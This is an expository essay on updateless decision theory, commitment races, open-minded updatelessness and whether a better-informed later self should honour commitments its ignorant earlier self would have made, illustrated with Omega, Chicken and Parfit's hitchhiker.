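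Another commenter proposed an agent that ignores observations but responds to calculations, so it never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay on a logical coin, but the commenter expected such offers to be rare, and thought the agent could make a separate commitment if it anticipated one. Soto had three objections. Philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that we can cleanly separate facts known by reasoning from facts known by observation. Other agents may not agree to give up the advantages of ignoring calculations. And the agent would have to make the separate commitment early, when it might still be badly informed.

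The commenter was willing to accept some losses, which is reasonable at the stakes used so far. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting Omega, refusing costs it $4.95 in expectation, a small loss to accept for never having to fear its own thoughts. The expected loss is much larger if bargains with the same structure are common. Soto thinks they are, because two agents that can predict each other face something like Omega's offer whenever they negotiate.

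### Committing before the other driver does

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The table shows one driver's payoffs, and the other driver's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other swerves | The other keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| Keep going | 0 | −10 |

A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver now gets −10 if he drives straight and −1 if he swerves, so he swerves, and she gets 0. He could have done the same to her, so each of them wants to go first.

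In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences will often be in this position. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. "Before" refers to how much each agent has found out about the other when it commits, not to clock time. An agent can find out by watching the other, simulating it, or just thinking carefully about its incentives.

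This is why the race rewards binding before thinking. Suppose each driver believes there is a 2% chance that the other will commit without looking. Committing is worth 0.02 × (−10) = −0.2. If she waits, she will have to swerve in the 2% of cases where he has committed, and otherwise they will both swerve, so waiting is worth

0.02 × (−1) + 0.98 × (−0.5) = −0.51

Both drivers commit, and they crash. With a little more thought, each could have worked out that the other had the same numbers and would probably commit too. But a driver who works this out will swerve, so an opponent who expects her to work it out has a strong reason to commit. Refusing to think therefore wins against an opponent who thinks, but leads to a crash if the opponent also refuses.

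Even commitments that aren't aggressive can cause trouble. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have $100 to divide and the first has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $33 and the second about $67. If each commits to the solution that favours it, their demands add up to about $117, and each sees the other as the bully.

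One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes agents to commit while they are still foolish. Another objection is that ruinous threats are rare among people. He replies that a program can bind itself just by changing its code, whereas people find it hard to commit to anything for life. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything. He is not certain that the problem is serious, and calls his claims "weakly held".

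Some readers of Soto's argument doubted that updateless agents would race. One objected that such an agent doesn't decide at any particular moment, because it only discovers what its program was always going to do. Soto answered that neither agent knows in advance what either program will do, so one can still gain an advantage by settling its policy after less thought. Demski had raised the same worry about policy selection, where each agent gains by consulting an earlier stage than the other.

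Another reader suggested that when a driver has already committed, an agent could sometimes keep going instead of swerving, just often enough to make the commitment a mistake. With the payoffs above, a committed driver gets 0 if the agent swerves and −10 if it doesn't, while two drivers who cooperate get −0.5 each. If the agent keeps going slightly more than 5% of the time, a driver does worse by committing than by cooperating. But when the agent meets a driver who has committed anyway, its own expected payoff falls from −1 to about −1.45.

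The suggestion works well against an opponent who predicts the agent's response before committing, but it doesn't help against one who commits without making any prediction. Soto also noted that the opponent might have committed to punishing this kind of resistance. And because the agent has to adopt the policy before it learns what the other driver has done, the policy is itself an early commitment, though a milder one.

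Soto thought that people could help a new AI by teaching it things that are almost certainly safe to know. His example was safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off than under its original strategy. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, warns that the parties may still fail to agree, because several such improvements may be available and they won't necessarily want to try the same one.

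### When the agent thinks of something new

An agent might avoid the worst of these outcomes by making a commitment that it can revise under strict conditions. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin developed this idea in *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2023) to deal with possibilities the agent has never conceived of. An agent can plan for swindlers if it gives them a probability of 1%, but not if the idea has never occurred to it.

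When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it can't simply update, because its old prior doesn't include that possibility. Macé and his co-authors propose that the agent work out the prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of everything it has thought of now. It would then follow the policy that would have been best under that prior, choosing only from those its past actions still allow. It wouldn't adjust the prior for what it has merely observed.

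The main example is a version of Chicken in which a perfect predictor moves first. Alice sees whether he has swerved, then chooses. If he predicts that she would swerve after seeing him keep going, he keeps going and she gets −1. If he predicts that she would keep going no matter what, he swerves and she gets 0. Alice therefore commits to keep going whatever she sees.

But some predictors are reckless and keep going whatever they predict. If Alice assigns probability p to meeting a reckless predictor, her commitment is worth −10 × p, because she crashes whenever she meets one. A policy of swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1 against either kind. So she should choose that policy if p is above 1/10.

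Suppose Alice has never thought of the reckless predictor. She makes her commitment, expects the predictor to swerve, and sees him keep going. It then occurs to her that he might be reckless. A closed-minded agent ignores the idea and crashes, while an open-minded one asks what p should have been. If Alice thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, p is 1/2 and she swerves. If she thinks p should have been 5%, she keeps going, even though the car is coming towards her.

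| How Alice decides after seeing him keep going | Value if p should have been 5% | Value if p should have been 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded: sticks to the commitment | −0.5 | −5 |
| Open-minded: revises the prior and follows the best policy | −0.5 | −1 |
| Takes his move as given and chooses the best reply | −1 | −1 |

The open-minded agent does at least as well as the others in both columns. But an ordinary predictor can exploit her. If he foresees that she will think of the reckless predictor and swerve when he keeps going, he will keep going. She then gets −1 against him, while the closed-minded agent would have got 0.

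Macé and his co-authors wanted the agent's policy to be the best one by its revised prior, and they wanted nobody to be able to gain at the agent's expense by making it aware of something. They show that an agent can't always have both properties. Their preferred version of open-mindedness guarantees the first but not the second. They also define a version in which the agent refuses to revise whenever revising would make it exploitable. In this game, that agent keeps going, which is worth −5 by its own revised prior if p should have been 50%. They think this gives up too much value to avoid being exploited.

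Kokotajlo objected in the comments that the race would start again, because agents could behave outrageously to make each other consider new possibilities, and so change which commitments the others think they should have made. A co-author replied that an agent can be influenced this way only by possibilities it would have wanted to know about from the beginning. If Alice had given the reckless predictor a probability of 50% at the start, she would have planned to swerve and would have lost the same 1 unit. This is a good answer to the charge that open-mindedness makes her worse off than full awareness would, but an ordinary predictor still has a reason to act recklessly whenever that would push p above 10%.

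The paper lists three reasons an open-minded agent might still want to stop revising its policy. Continuing to revise may take too much computation, or may lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Other agents may also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

Open-mindedness helps considerably against the swindler. Suppose an agent has lost 20 bargains in a row before it first considers that someone might be choosing the digits. If it decides that it should have given this a probability of 1% at the outset, it stops immediately, because the best policy given that probability would have been to stop after 13 losses. It has lost $2,000 by then, whereas a closed-minded agent goes on to lose the other $98,000.

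The proposal's recommendation for the digits themselves is much less clear. Macé and his co-authors set aside how to choose a prior over logical facts, what it means to suppose that a false one is true, and whether to update on proofs. Suppose Omega shows an agent a mathematical claim it has never considered, along with a short proof that the agent has lost the toss. The agent becomes aware of the claim and learns whether it is true at the same moment. If the prior the agent "should have had" may draw on the proof, the winning case gets no weight and the agent refuses. If the prior may not draw on the proof, the agent has to reconstruct what it would have believed without it, which is the same problem that thin priors were meant to solve. Macé and his co-authors suggest Pettigrew's framework as a starting point for logical facts and hope that agents might discover good principles for setting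 such priors, but they admit that there may be none.

### Acting forever on a mistake

An agent can also bind itself badly just by getting the mathematics wrong, as Cole Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025). He argues that a prior that captures nothing about reality is just a set of mistaken beliefs. An ordinary agent with a reasonable prior will usually correct its mistakes as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps judging its policies by its original beliefs. If these include beliefs about mathematics, a single early error can commit it to a foolish policy for good.

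For example, suppose an agent assumes that the first digit of a large power of 2 is equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 9. Omega picks such powers at random. It asks for $100 if the first digit is odd and pays $140 if it is even, provided that the agent would have paid on an odd one. The agent gives "even" a probability of 4/9, so it values a commitment at

4/9 × $140 − 5/9 × $100 ≈ $6.67

But by Benford's law the digit is even only 39.11% of the time, so the commitment loses an average of about $6.14 per bargain. Over 1,000 bargains, the agent expects to gain about $6,700 but loses about $6,100. Nobody has cheated the agent, and it would see its mistake if it checked how often each digit came up.

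An updateless agent can sometimes correct such a mistake. If its prior had given some weight to Benford's law, its best policy might have been to watch the first few hundred digits and then decide, as with the balls drawn from the urn. Wyeth's criticism is strongest when the prior gave the truth far too little weight or none, which is more likely the earlier the agent fixes its prior. He found that supporters of UDT disagreed about how early that should be. Some would choose a point before the agent existed, in case somebody examined its program when deciding whether to create it. An agent that chose its commitments from that point would know only what pure reason could tell it about the universe.

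Wyeth considers two ways to avoid this. The first is to design a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become intelligent, though he doesn't know how to do this. The second is to start the agent with evidential decision theory and let it choose its commitments using everything it knows at the time, including any mathematics it has already done. It might need to do a great deal of mathematics before it saw any reason to modify itself, but nothing guarantees this. If it starts rewriting itself as soon as it is switched on, it will be nearly as ignorant as the updateless agent, and Wyeth thinks it is clearly unsafe to give a new agent the tools to modify itself.

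A prior can also do harm by giving weight to possibilities that the agent later has every reason to dismiss. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a Lizard World whose inhabitants richly reward agents for following an ordinary, updating decision theory everywhere. Suppose an agent's prior gives this world a probability of 1% and the reward is worth $1 million. Refusing to pay Omega on Earth is then worth $10,000 in expectation, while paying is worth only about 0.99 × $4,950 = $4,900. The agent therefore refuses, however much evidence it collects that it lives on Earth. Demski argues that agents need broad priors to learn, and that broad priors include many worlds like this.

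In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader replied that ordinary agents have the same problem, since they might believe in a god who rewards them after death for not eating apples, but thought a reasonable prior would give such ideas very little weight. Demski answered that the problem is worse for UDT, because an updating agent has more ways to deal with strange hypotheses. Another reader pointed out there should also be worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward. Demski conceded he had overstated his case, but didn't expect everything to cancel out.

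Demski suggests that an agent might stay updateless about recent facts while eventually accepting old ones. It would always choose its policy using its beliefs from an earlier time, and that earlier time would keep moving forward. In his example, Omega returns every week with the same digit of pi, asking for $100 each time if the digit is even and offering $10,000 each time if it is odd. A strictly updateless agent pays forever. If an agent following Demski's suggestion takes 100 weeks to accept that the digit is even, it pays $10,000 in total and then stops. It would have received $1 million if the digit had been odd, so by its original probabilities the limited commitment was worth $495,000.

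Under the same weights, each further week of paying would have been worth another $4,950, so the agent's first self would still want to remove the time limit. Demski accepts that any departure from updatelessness can create such an incentive. He replies that an agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself out of ignorance anyway, and that a reason for a commitment that comes from the prior isn't necessarily a good one.

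## Whether a later self should comply when nothing binds it

An agent has just proved that the digit is even, and Omega asks it for $100. The agent never signed a contract, nobody wrote "pay" into its program, and it gave such offers no thought beforehand. Its ignorant earlier self could have gained $4,950 in expectation by binding it, but did nothing. The informed agent now has to decide whether to act as if that self had bound it. People who agree that the ignorant agent should bind itself often disagree about whether an informed agent that nobody bound should comply. (Assume for now that the agent is sure it isn't a copy that Omega is testing.)

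Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of all possible plans. A plan is rationally implementable if, at each point where the agent has to act, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. Before the calculation, "pay, whatever the digit turns out to be" is choosable, but it may not be implementable once the agent knows the digit.

One response is that both sides are right but are answering different questions. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* argues that someone who can commit beforehand should commit to leaving the small box, while someone who is already choosing should take both. Applied to the digit, this view implies that the ignorant agent should bind itself and the informed agent should keep its money. Supporters of compliance think this gives up too much.

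### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

One defence of ordinary decision theory is that its bad results come from the agent's inability to bind itself. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) examines this defence, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking one more leaves her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

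According to the defence, Eve's loss shows only that it is useful to be able to bind oneself. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, and that her success there doesn't excuse the advice given to an Eve who can't. The excuse would work if no rule could help an Eve who can't bind herself, but a rule can help her by telling her to do what she would have bound herself to do.

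He calls this cohesive decision theory. Let s be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision the agent might face, given its beliefs, its utilities and its options at the time. The strategy's value is

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w), summed over all worlds w

Here ic(w : s) is the agent's initial credence in world w on the supposition that it follows s, and iu(w) is the initial utility of w. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and does what that strategy prescribes for the present situation. This is very close to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. It doesn't require willpower, foresight or an earlier promise, so it applies even to an agent that has never heard of Omega. If the agent's initial credence in "odd" was 0.5, the strategy of paying is worth $4,950, so the informed agent should pay.

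Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by its initial credences, when it now has better ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the question assumes that cohesive decision theory is wrong. He thinks we should judge a decision rule by whether it gives the right advice in particular cases.

This is a fair answer to the charge of irrationality, but the theory still depends on our intuitions about cases, which are mixed. Meacham concedes that under his theory an alcoholic should go to a bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she expects to drink once there. Few people will find it obvious that an agent should hand over $100 because of a digit it knows is even.

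Demski gives a different argument in *Coherent Care*, contrasting advising someone who has already seen the boxes with designing a decision procedure. A designer puts the whole procedure into the problem, lets Omega consult it as often as the problem requires, and looks at the average result. By this standard, a procedure that pays is better than one that refuses. Demski adds that something is a single agent because its parts serve a shared purpose, as an animal's heart and teeth do. Good advice shouldn't set those parts against each other, and an agent that would refuse on "even" to save $100 costs itself $10,000 on "odd".

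### What changes when the credences are about mathematics

Meacham's theory treats initial credences as a probability function over a space of possibilities. If the possibilities are the logically possible worlds, the digit is even in all of them, so the initial credence in "odd" is zero and paying is worth −$100. The theory can recommend paying only if the space also includes worlds that the agent had not yet ruled out, like Pettigrew's personally possible worlds.

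It also needs to specify whose ignorance counts. Meacham considers three readings of "initial credences", and each runs into trouble with mathematics:

- They could be the first credences the agent ever had. Meacham finds this arbitrary, and the agent may have had no opinion about the digit then, or a silly one.
- They could be the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all, which is the reading he prefers to the first. But an agent can prove that the digit is even without any evidence about the world, so for this purpose a finished calculation would have to count as evidence.
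- They could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. An ideal reasoner would know the digit already, so this subject would have to share the agent's limits on computation.

Meacham gives a second formula, which uses only the agent's present state of mind. It replaces the initial utilities with the current ones, and the initial credences with what the agent now thinks they might have been. This makes no difference for a coin toss, but when an agent's "values" shift because it learns something, the verdict depends on how we describe the shift.

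Suppose we say that the proof changed the agent's credences and left its utilities alone. The formula combines the old credences of 0.5 with unchanged utilities, so paying is worth $4,950. Now suppose that, like Benson-Tilsen, we count the proof as a change of values. The credences are still 0.5 each, but everything in the even world now counts double and everything in the odd world counts for nothing. Paying is then worth

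0.5 × 2 × (−$100) + 0.5 × 0 × $10,000 = −$100

and the agent should refuse. Since the agent's choices between ordinary bets can't tell us which description is correct, they can't tell us what this version of the theory recommends either. Meacham's first formula avoids the problem because it takes both the credences and the utilities from the beginning.

The argument from average results needs a similar correction. If a thousand agents each face Omega with their own coin toss, about half of those willing to pay will collect $10,000. The payers will be richer on average than the refusers, and they can cite this in favor of paying, as one-boxers cite their greater wealth in Newcomb's problem. But if all thousand agents face the same even digit of pi, every agent that pays ends up $100 poorer than every agent that refuses, so the refusers can use the same argument in favor of refusing.

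Demski's averages use the objective probabilities built into a problem, and the objective probability that this digit is odd is zero. He also wants the agent's expectations to match what actually happens, and a 50% expectation for this one digit doesn't. Letting Omega pick the digit at random would fix both problems, but only because an odd digit would then be possible. If the digit is fixed, the average has to use the agent's earlier weights, and the informed agent is asking why it should still use those.

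### The earlier self as another agent

The philosopher Brian Hedden uses the name *time-slice rationality* for the view that a later self shouldn't comply when nothing binds it. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes it as the claim that every basic requirement of rationality concerns how an agent's attitudes and acts fit together at a single time. The main motivation is that rationality should guide an agent from its current perspective. "Buy the winning lottery ticket" is useless advice to someone who doesn't know which ticket will win. Similarly, "do what you planned yesterday" doesn't help someone who has forgotten the plan, although "do what you now believe you planned" might.

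This argument alone doesn't defeat cohesive decision theory, because Meacham's second formula uses only what the agent now believes and values, including its beliefs about its earlier credences. The agent can therefore follow it without access to the past. But Hedden also holds that an agent's beliefs about its own attitudes at other times should play the same role in its reasoning as its beliefs about other people's attitudes. Meacham's formula conflicts with this because it gives the agent's initial credences a role that it gives to nobody else's.

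Anthony DiGiovanni applies the view to updateless decision theory. He treats "you at time 0" and "you at time 1" as different decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and ordinary decision theory is enough to show why. But merely intending that the later self will pay doesn't bind it or oblige it to pay, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it.

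DiGiovanni considers the objection that we follow through on our intentions all the time. He replies that usually nothing relevant has changed since we formed the intention, or the later self has its own reasons to go along. Someone who promised to keep a friend's secret will feel guilty about revealing it, but someone who sees exactly what is in two open boxes has no such motive for leaving money behind. He also rejects the objection that paying is still the best policy, because it is best only from a perspective that is uncertain about something the agent now knows. He concludes that the objection assumes the updatelessness it is meant to prove.

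It may still feel irrational for an agent to undo what its earlier self wanted. In Doody's example, someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. She has certainly lost ten cents for nothing and, like Eve, is worse off in the actual world. But the agent that refuses Omega ends up with $0, and given that the digit is even, no other option would have left it with more. It is worse off only on an average that includes a case it has ruled out.

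Doody thinks that we judge such histories harshly when they spoil a flattering story about ourselves. He imagines a game show contestant who puts a $50 voucher in the box containing a beach holiday, then decides she would rather ski and looks foolish when she takes the other box without the voucher. Suppose instead that a die roll decides which box holds her favourite prize, and she puts the voucher in the likelier one. If the roll goes against her, giving up the voucher looks like bad luck. An agent that refuses Omega after proving that the digit is even seems more like the contestant in this second case, since its preference between outcomes hasn't changed and it has only learned that the facts went against it.

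An unbound agent can still lose money for certain if it ignores what its later self will do. Suppose a trader sells the ignorant agent a contract for $50 that forces it to pay Omega, and will later cancel the contract for another $50. If the digit is even, the informed agent will cancel, because that is cheaper than paying Omega. Omega foresees this and pays no reward if the digit is odd. The agent therefore loses $100 if the digit is even and $50 if it is odd. The ignorant agent can avoid this loss by predicting that its later self will cancel and refusing to buy the contract, so the later self doesn't need to defer to the earlier one.

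DiGiovanni accepts that an agent might benefit from convincing itself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. He doubts that this will justify updatelessness in every case, and gives logical updatelessness as an example, because the agent never had an earlier self that didn't know the relevant facts. This is a good objection to deferring to an imaginary self that didn't know that 2 + 2 = 4. It is much weaker when the fact is a distant digit of pi that the agent computed this morning, because yesterday's self didn't know the digit and would have wanted to commit.

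### One promise to cover everything

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a compromise on the word "rational". It proposes making a single "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Later compliance is then a kind of loyalty to one's past self, and nobody has to call each sacrifice rational.

The post tests this on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. Omega has predicted whether you will take the left box or the right one. Taking the right box will cover your room in glitter. Omega puts a bomb in the left box only if it predicts that you will take the right one, and it errs once in 10^24 predictions. You can see a bomb in the left box. Someone who would rather accept a 1 in 10^24 chance of burning to death than clean up glitter would have committed to taking the left box, so the great commitment requires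 taking it even after seeing the bomb.

The proposal is attractive for an agent that can carry it out, and it covers a coin whose other result, in the post's words, "could never have been real". But it doesn't tell the agent in our example what to do. If the great commitment controls what the later self does, the agent is bound after all. Otherwise it is an intention, and DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. The post compares it to telling yourself to get up early, which often works, but treats it as an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment in front of a live bomb. An agent that never made the commitment also has no past promise to be loyal to.

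### Wei Dai's question about the better-informed self

DiGiovanni asked Wei Dai why he expected his future self to honour a commitment to updateless decision theory when breaking it would be better from that self's point of view. Dai said he no longer fully endorsed the theory, although he still preferred it to any other specific proposal. He said that if his future self followed it, it would be because that self thought it was the right thing to do, not because of an earlier commitment.

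DiGiovanni then said that he cares intrinsically only about the real world and saw no independent reason to act as if he cared about worlds that don't exist. This view isn't selfish, since he might care about everyone in the real world.

Dai was puzzled about why you would ever want to overrule your later self if you care only about the real world and are sure there is just one. Your later self wants what you want and knows more about which world is real. He thought overruling it would make more sense if all possible worlds existed and your values kept narrowing to the worlds you might still be in, because your earlier and later selves would then want different things. But it seemed odd to him that an altruist's concern would shrink like this.

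DiGiovanni answered with a case known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to the city only if the driver predicts that the man will pay on arrival. In the desert, the man wants the driver to predict that he will pay. At the cash machine, he has already been saved and would be better off keeping his money. The man's earlier and later selves care about the same real world, but they have different incentives because they know different things. DiGiovanni thought it confusing to call this a difference in values.

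This seems to explain why the earlier self wants to bind the later one. A better-informed self is normally a better judge, but here the driver's prediction depends on what that self will do with its information. Good's theorem fails here for the same reason. The ignorant agent facing Omega can also want to be bound while caring only about the real world, because for all it knows, the digit really is odd. Dai's puzzle therefore doesn't show that the agent cares about impossible worlds.

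By the same explanation, the later self has no reason to pay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, asks why a man who would gladly rig up a bomb to force himself to pay the driver shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. DiGiovanni compares paying after the rescue to the man's mother, who values his life as much as he does, burning $5 because the harmless driver demands it, which she has no reason to do. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the driver made no prediction about the mother, but it shows that once the man is safe, nobody who cares about him gains anything from the payment.

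### A compromise among possible selves

Paul Christiano's position lies between these two. He agrees with Dai that the agent's values can change when it learns something, but he thinks an agent has unusually good reason to prevent a change whose outcome is uncertain. If your preferences will turn into either A or B at random, it is worth giving something up to make them turn into a suitably weighted mixture of A and B instead. Your present values are such a mixture, so keeping them is a reasonable compromise among the people you might become.

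He thinks that once the change has happened, the later self has no more reason to go back than the creature whose goals change at midnight. He had suggested that the creature's Tuesday self might return the help its Monday self gave if the Monday self had predicted that it would. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that this works only for agents that are already updateless or that suspect they exist in someone's imagination.

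Another commenter argued that when every possible future self would gain from a trade, those selves may be similar enough to cooperate without being bound, provided they follow evidential decision theory. On this view, binding mainly adds the power to change which selves come to exist and to impose one-way transfers from selves that would give up little to selves that would gain a lot. The commenter still approved of binding, but thought that trades in which everyone gains were only a small part of its benefits.

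Omega's offer is a one-way transfer. We could turn it into a trade by adding a second Omega with the opposite terms. It would ask for $100 if the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, it would pay $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been odd.

| | Digit even | Digit odd |
|---|---|---|
| One Omega, agent always pays | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Two Omegas with opposite terms, agent always pays | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
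| Agent always refuses | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the agent has proved that the digit is even and doesn't yet know whether the second Omega will reward it. An evidential agent may treat paying the first Omega as a sign that it would also have paid the second had the digit been odd. If paying raises the probability it assigns to getting the $10,000 by more than one percentage point, it should pay even though nothing binds it. A causal agent will refuse, since its payment doesn't cause the reward.

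In this version it doesn't matter that the self on the odd digit was never possible, because the $10,000 arrives in the real world, though the second Omega still needs some way to decide what that self would have done. With only one Omega, the whole benefit goes to the impossible self. The compromise still gives the ignorant agent a reason to bind itself, because it can't tell which of its two possible selves is the impossible one and can weigh them as it weighs the two sides of a parity bet. After the proof, the only party to the compromise left is the one that has to pay.

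After a coin toss, an agent that knows the result might still pay for the sake of the self that saw heads, if it believes that self exists on another branch of reality or cares about people who might have existed. A proof of a logical fact removes the first reason, because no branch exists where the fact is false, and makes the second harder to defend, because the other self could not have existed.

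A commenter on a related discussion tried to defend compliance by adding a third agent, one that doesn't know whether the digit is even or odd, to the agent that knows it is even and the impossible one that knows it is odd. The informed agent may have no reason to consider the impossible one directly, but it has reason to consider the ignorant agent, which does consider the impossible one. The three could therefore settle on a policy together. This avoids the problem of impossibility, since the ignorant agent did exist. But it works only if the informed agent has some reason to give weight to what its ignorant self wanted, and under time-slice rationality, it has no special reason to.

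Whether the later self complies may depend on what the agent cares about. Demski argues for updatelessness in *Coherent Care*, but he allows for this possibility by suggesting that an agent may be uncertain about its values as well as about the facts. If it wants good outcomes only in the real world, then its uncertainty about how Omega's coin lands is part of its uncertainty about what it values, and it may refuse to pay. He says he hasn't fully worked this out. If the argument holds for coins, it should hold at least as well for digits of pi. *You're Not One "You"* describes the choice of which self to favour as a free parameter, and finds no non-circular way to settle it.

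An agent that cares only about the real world could still have a reason to pay if it thinks it might be a copy. Christiano says he can't tell whether he is thinking about worlds that don't exist or is in one that someone in the real world is thinking about. If the agent thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that it is a copy whose calculation Omega has altered, and it cares about the real agent's winnings, it should pay based on its present beliefs, whatever its earlier self wanted.
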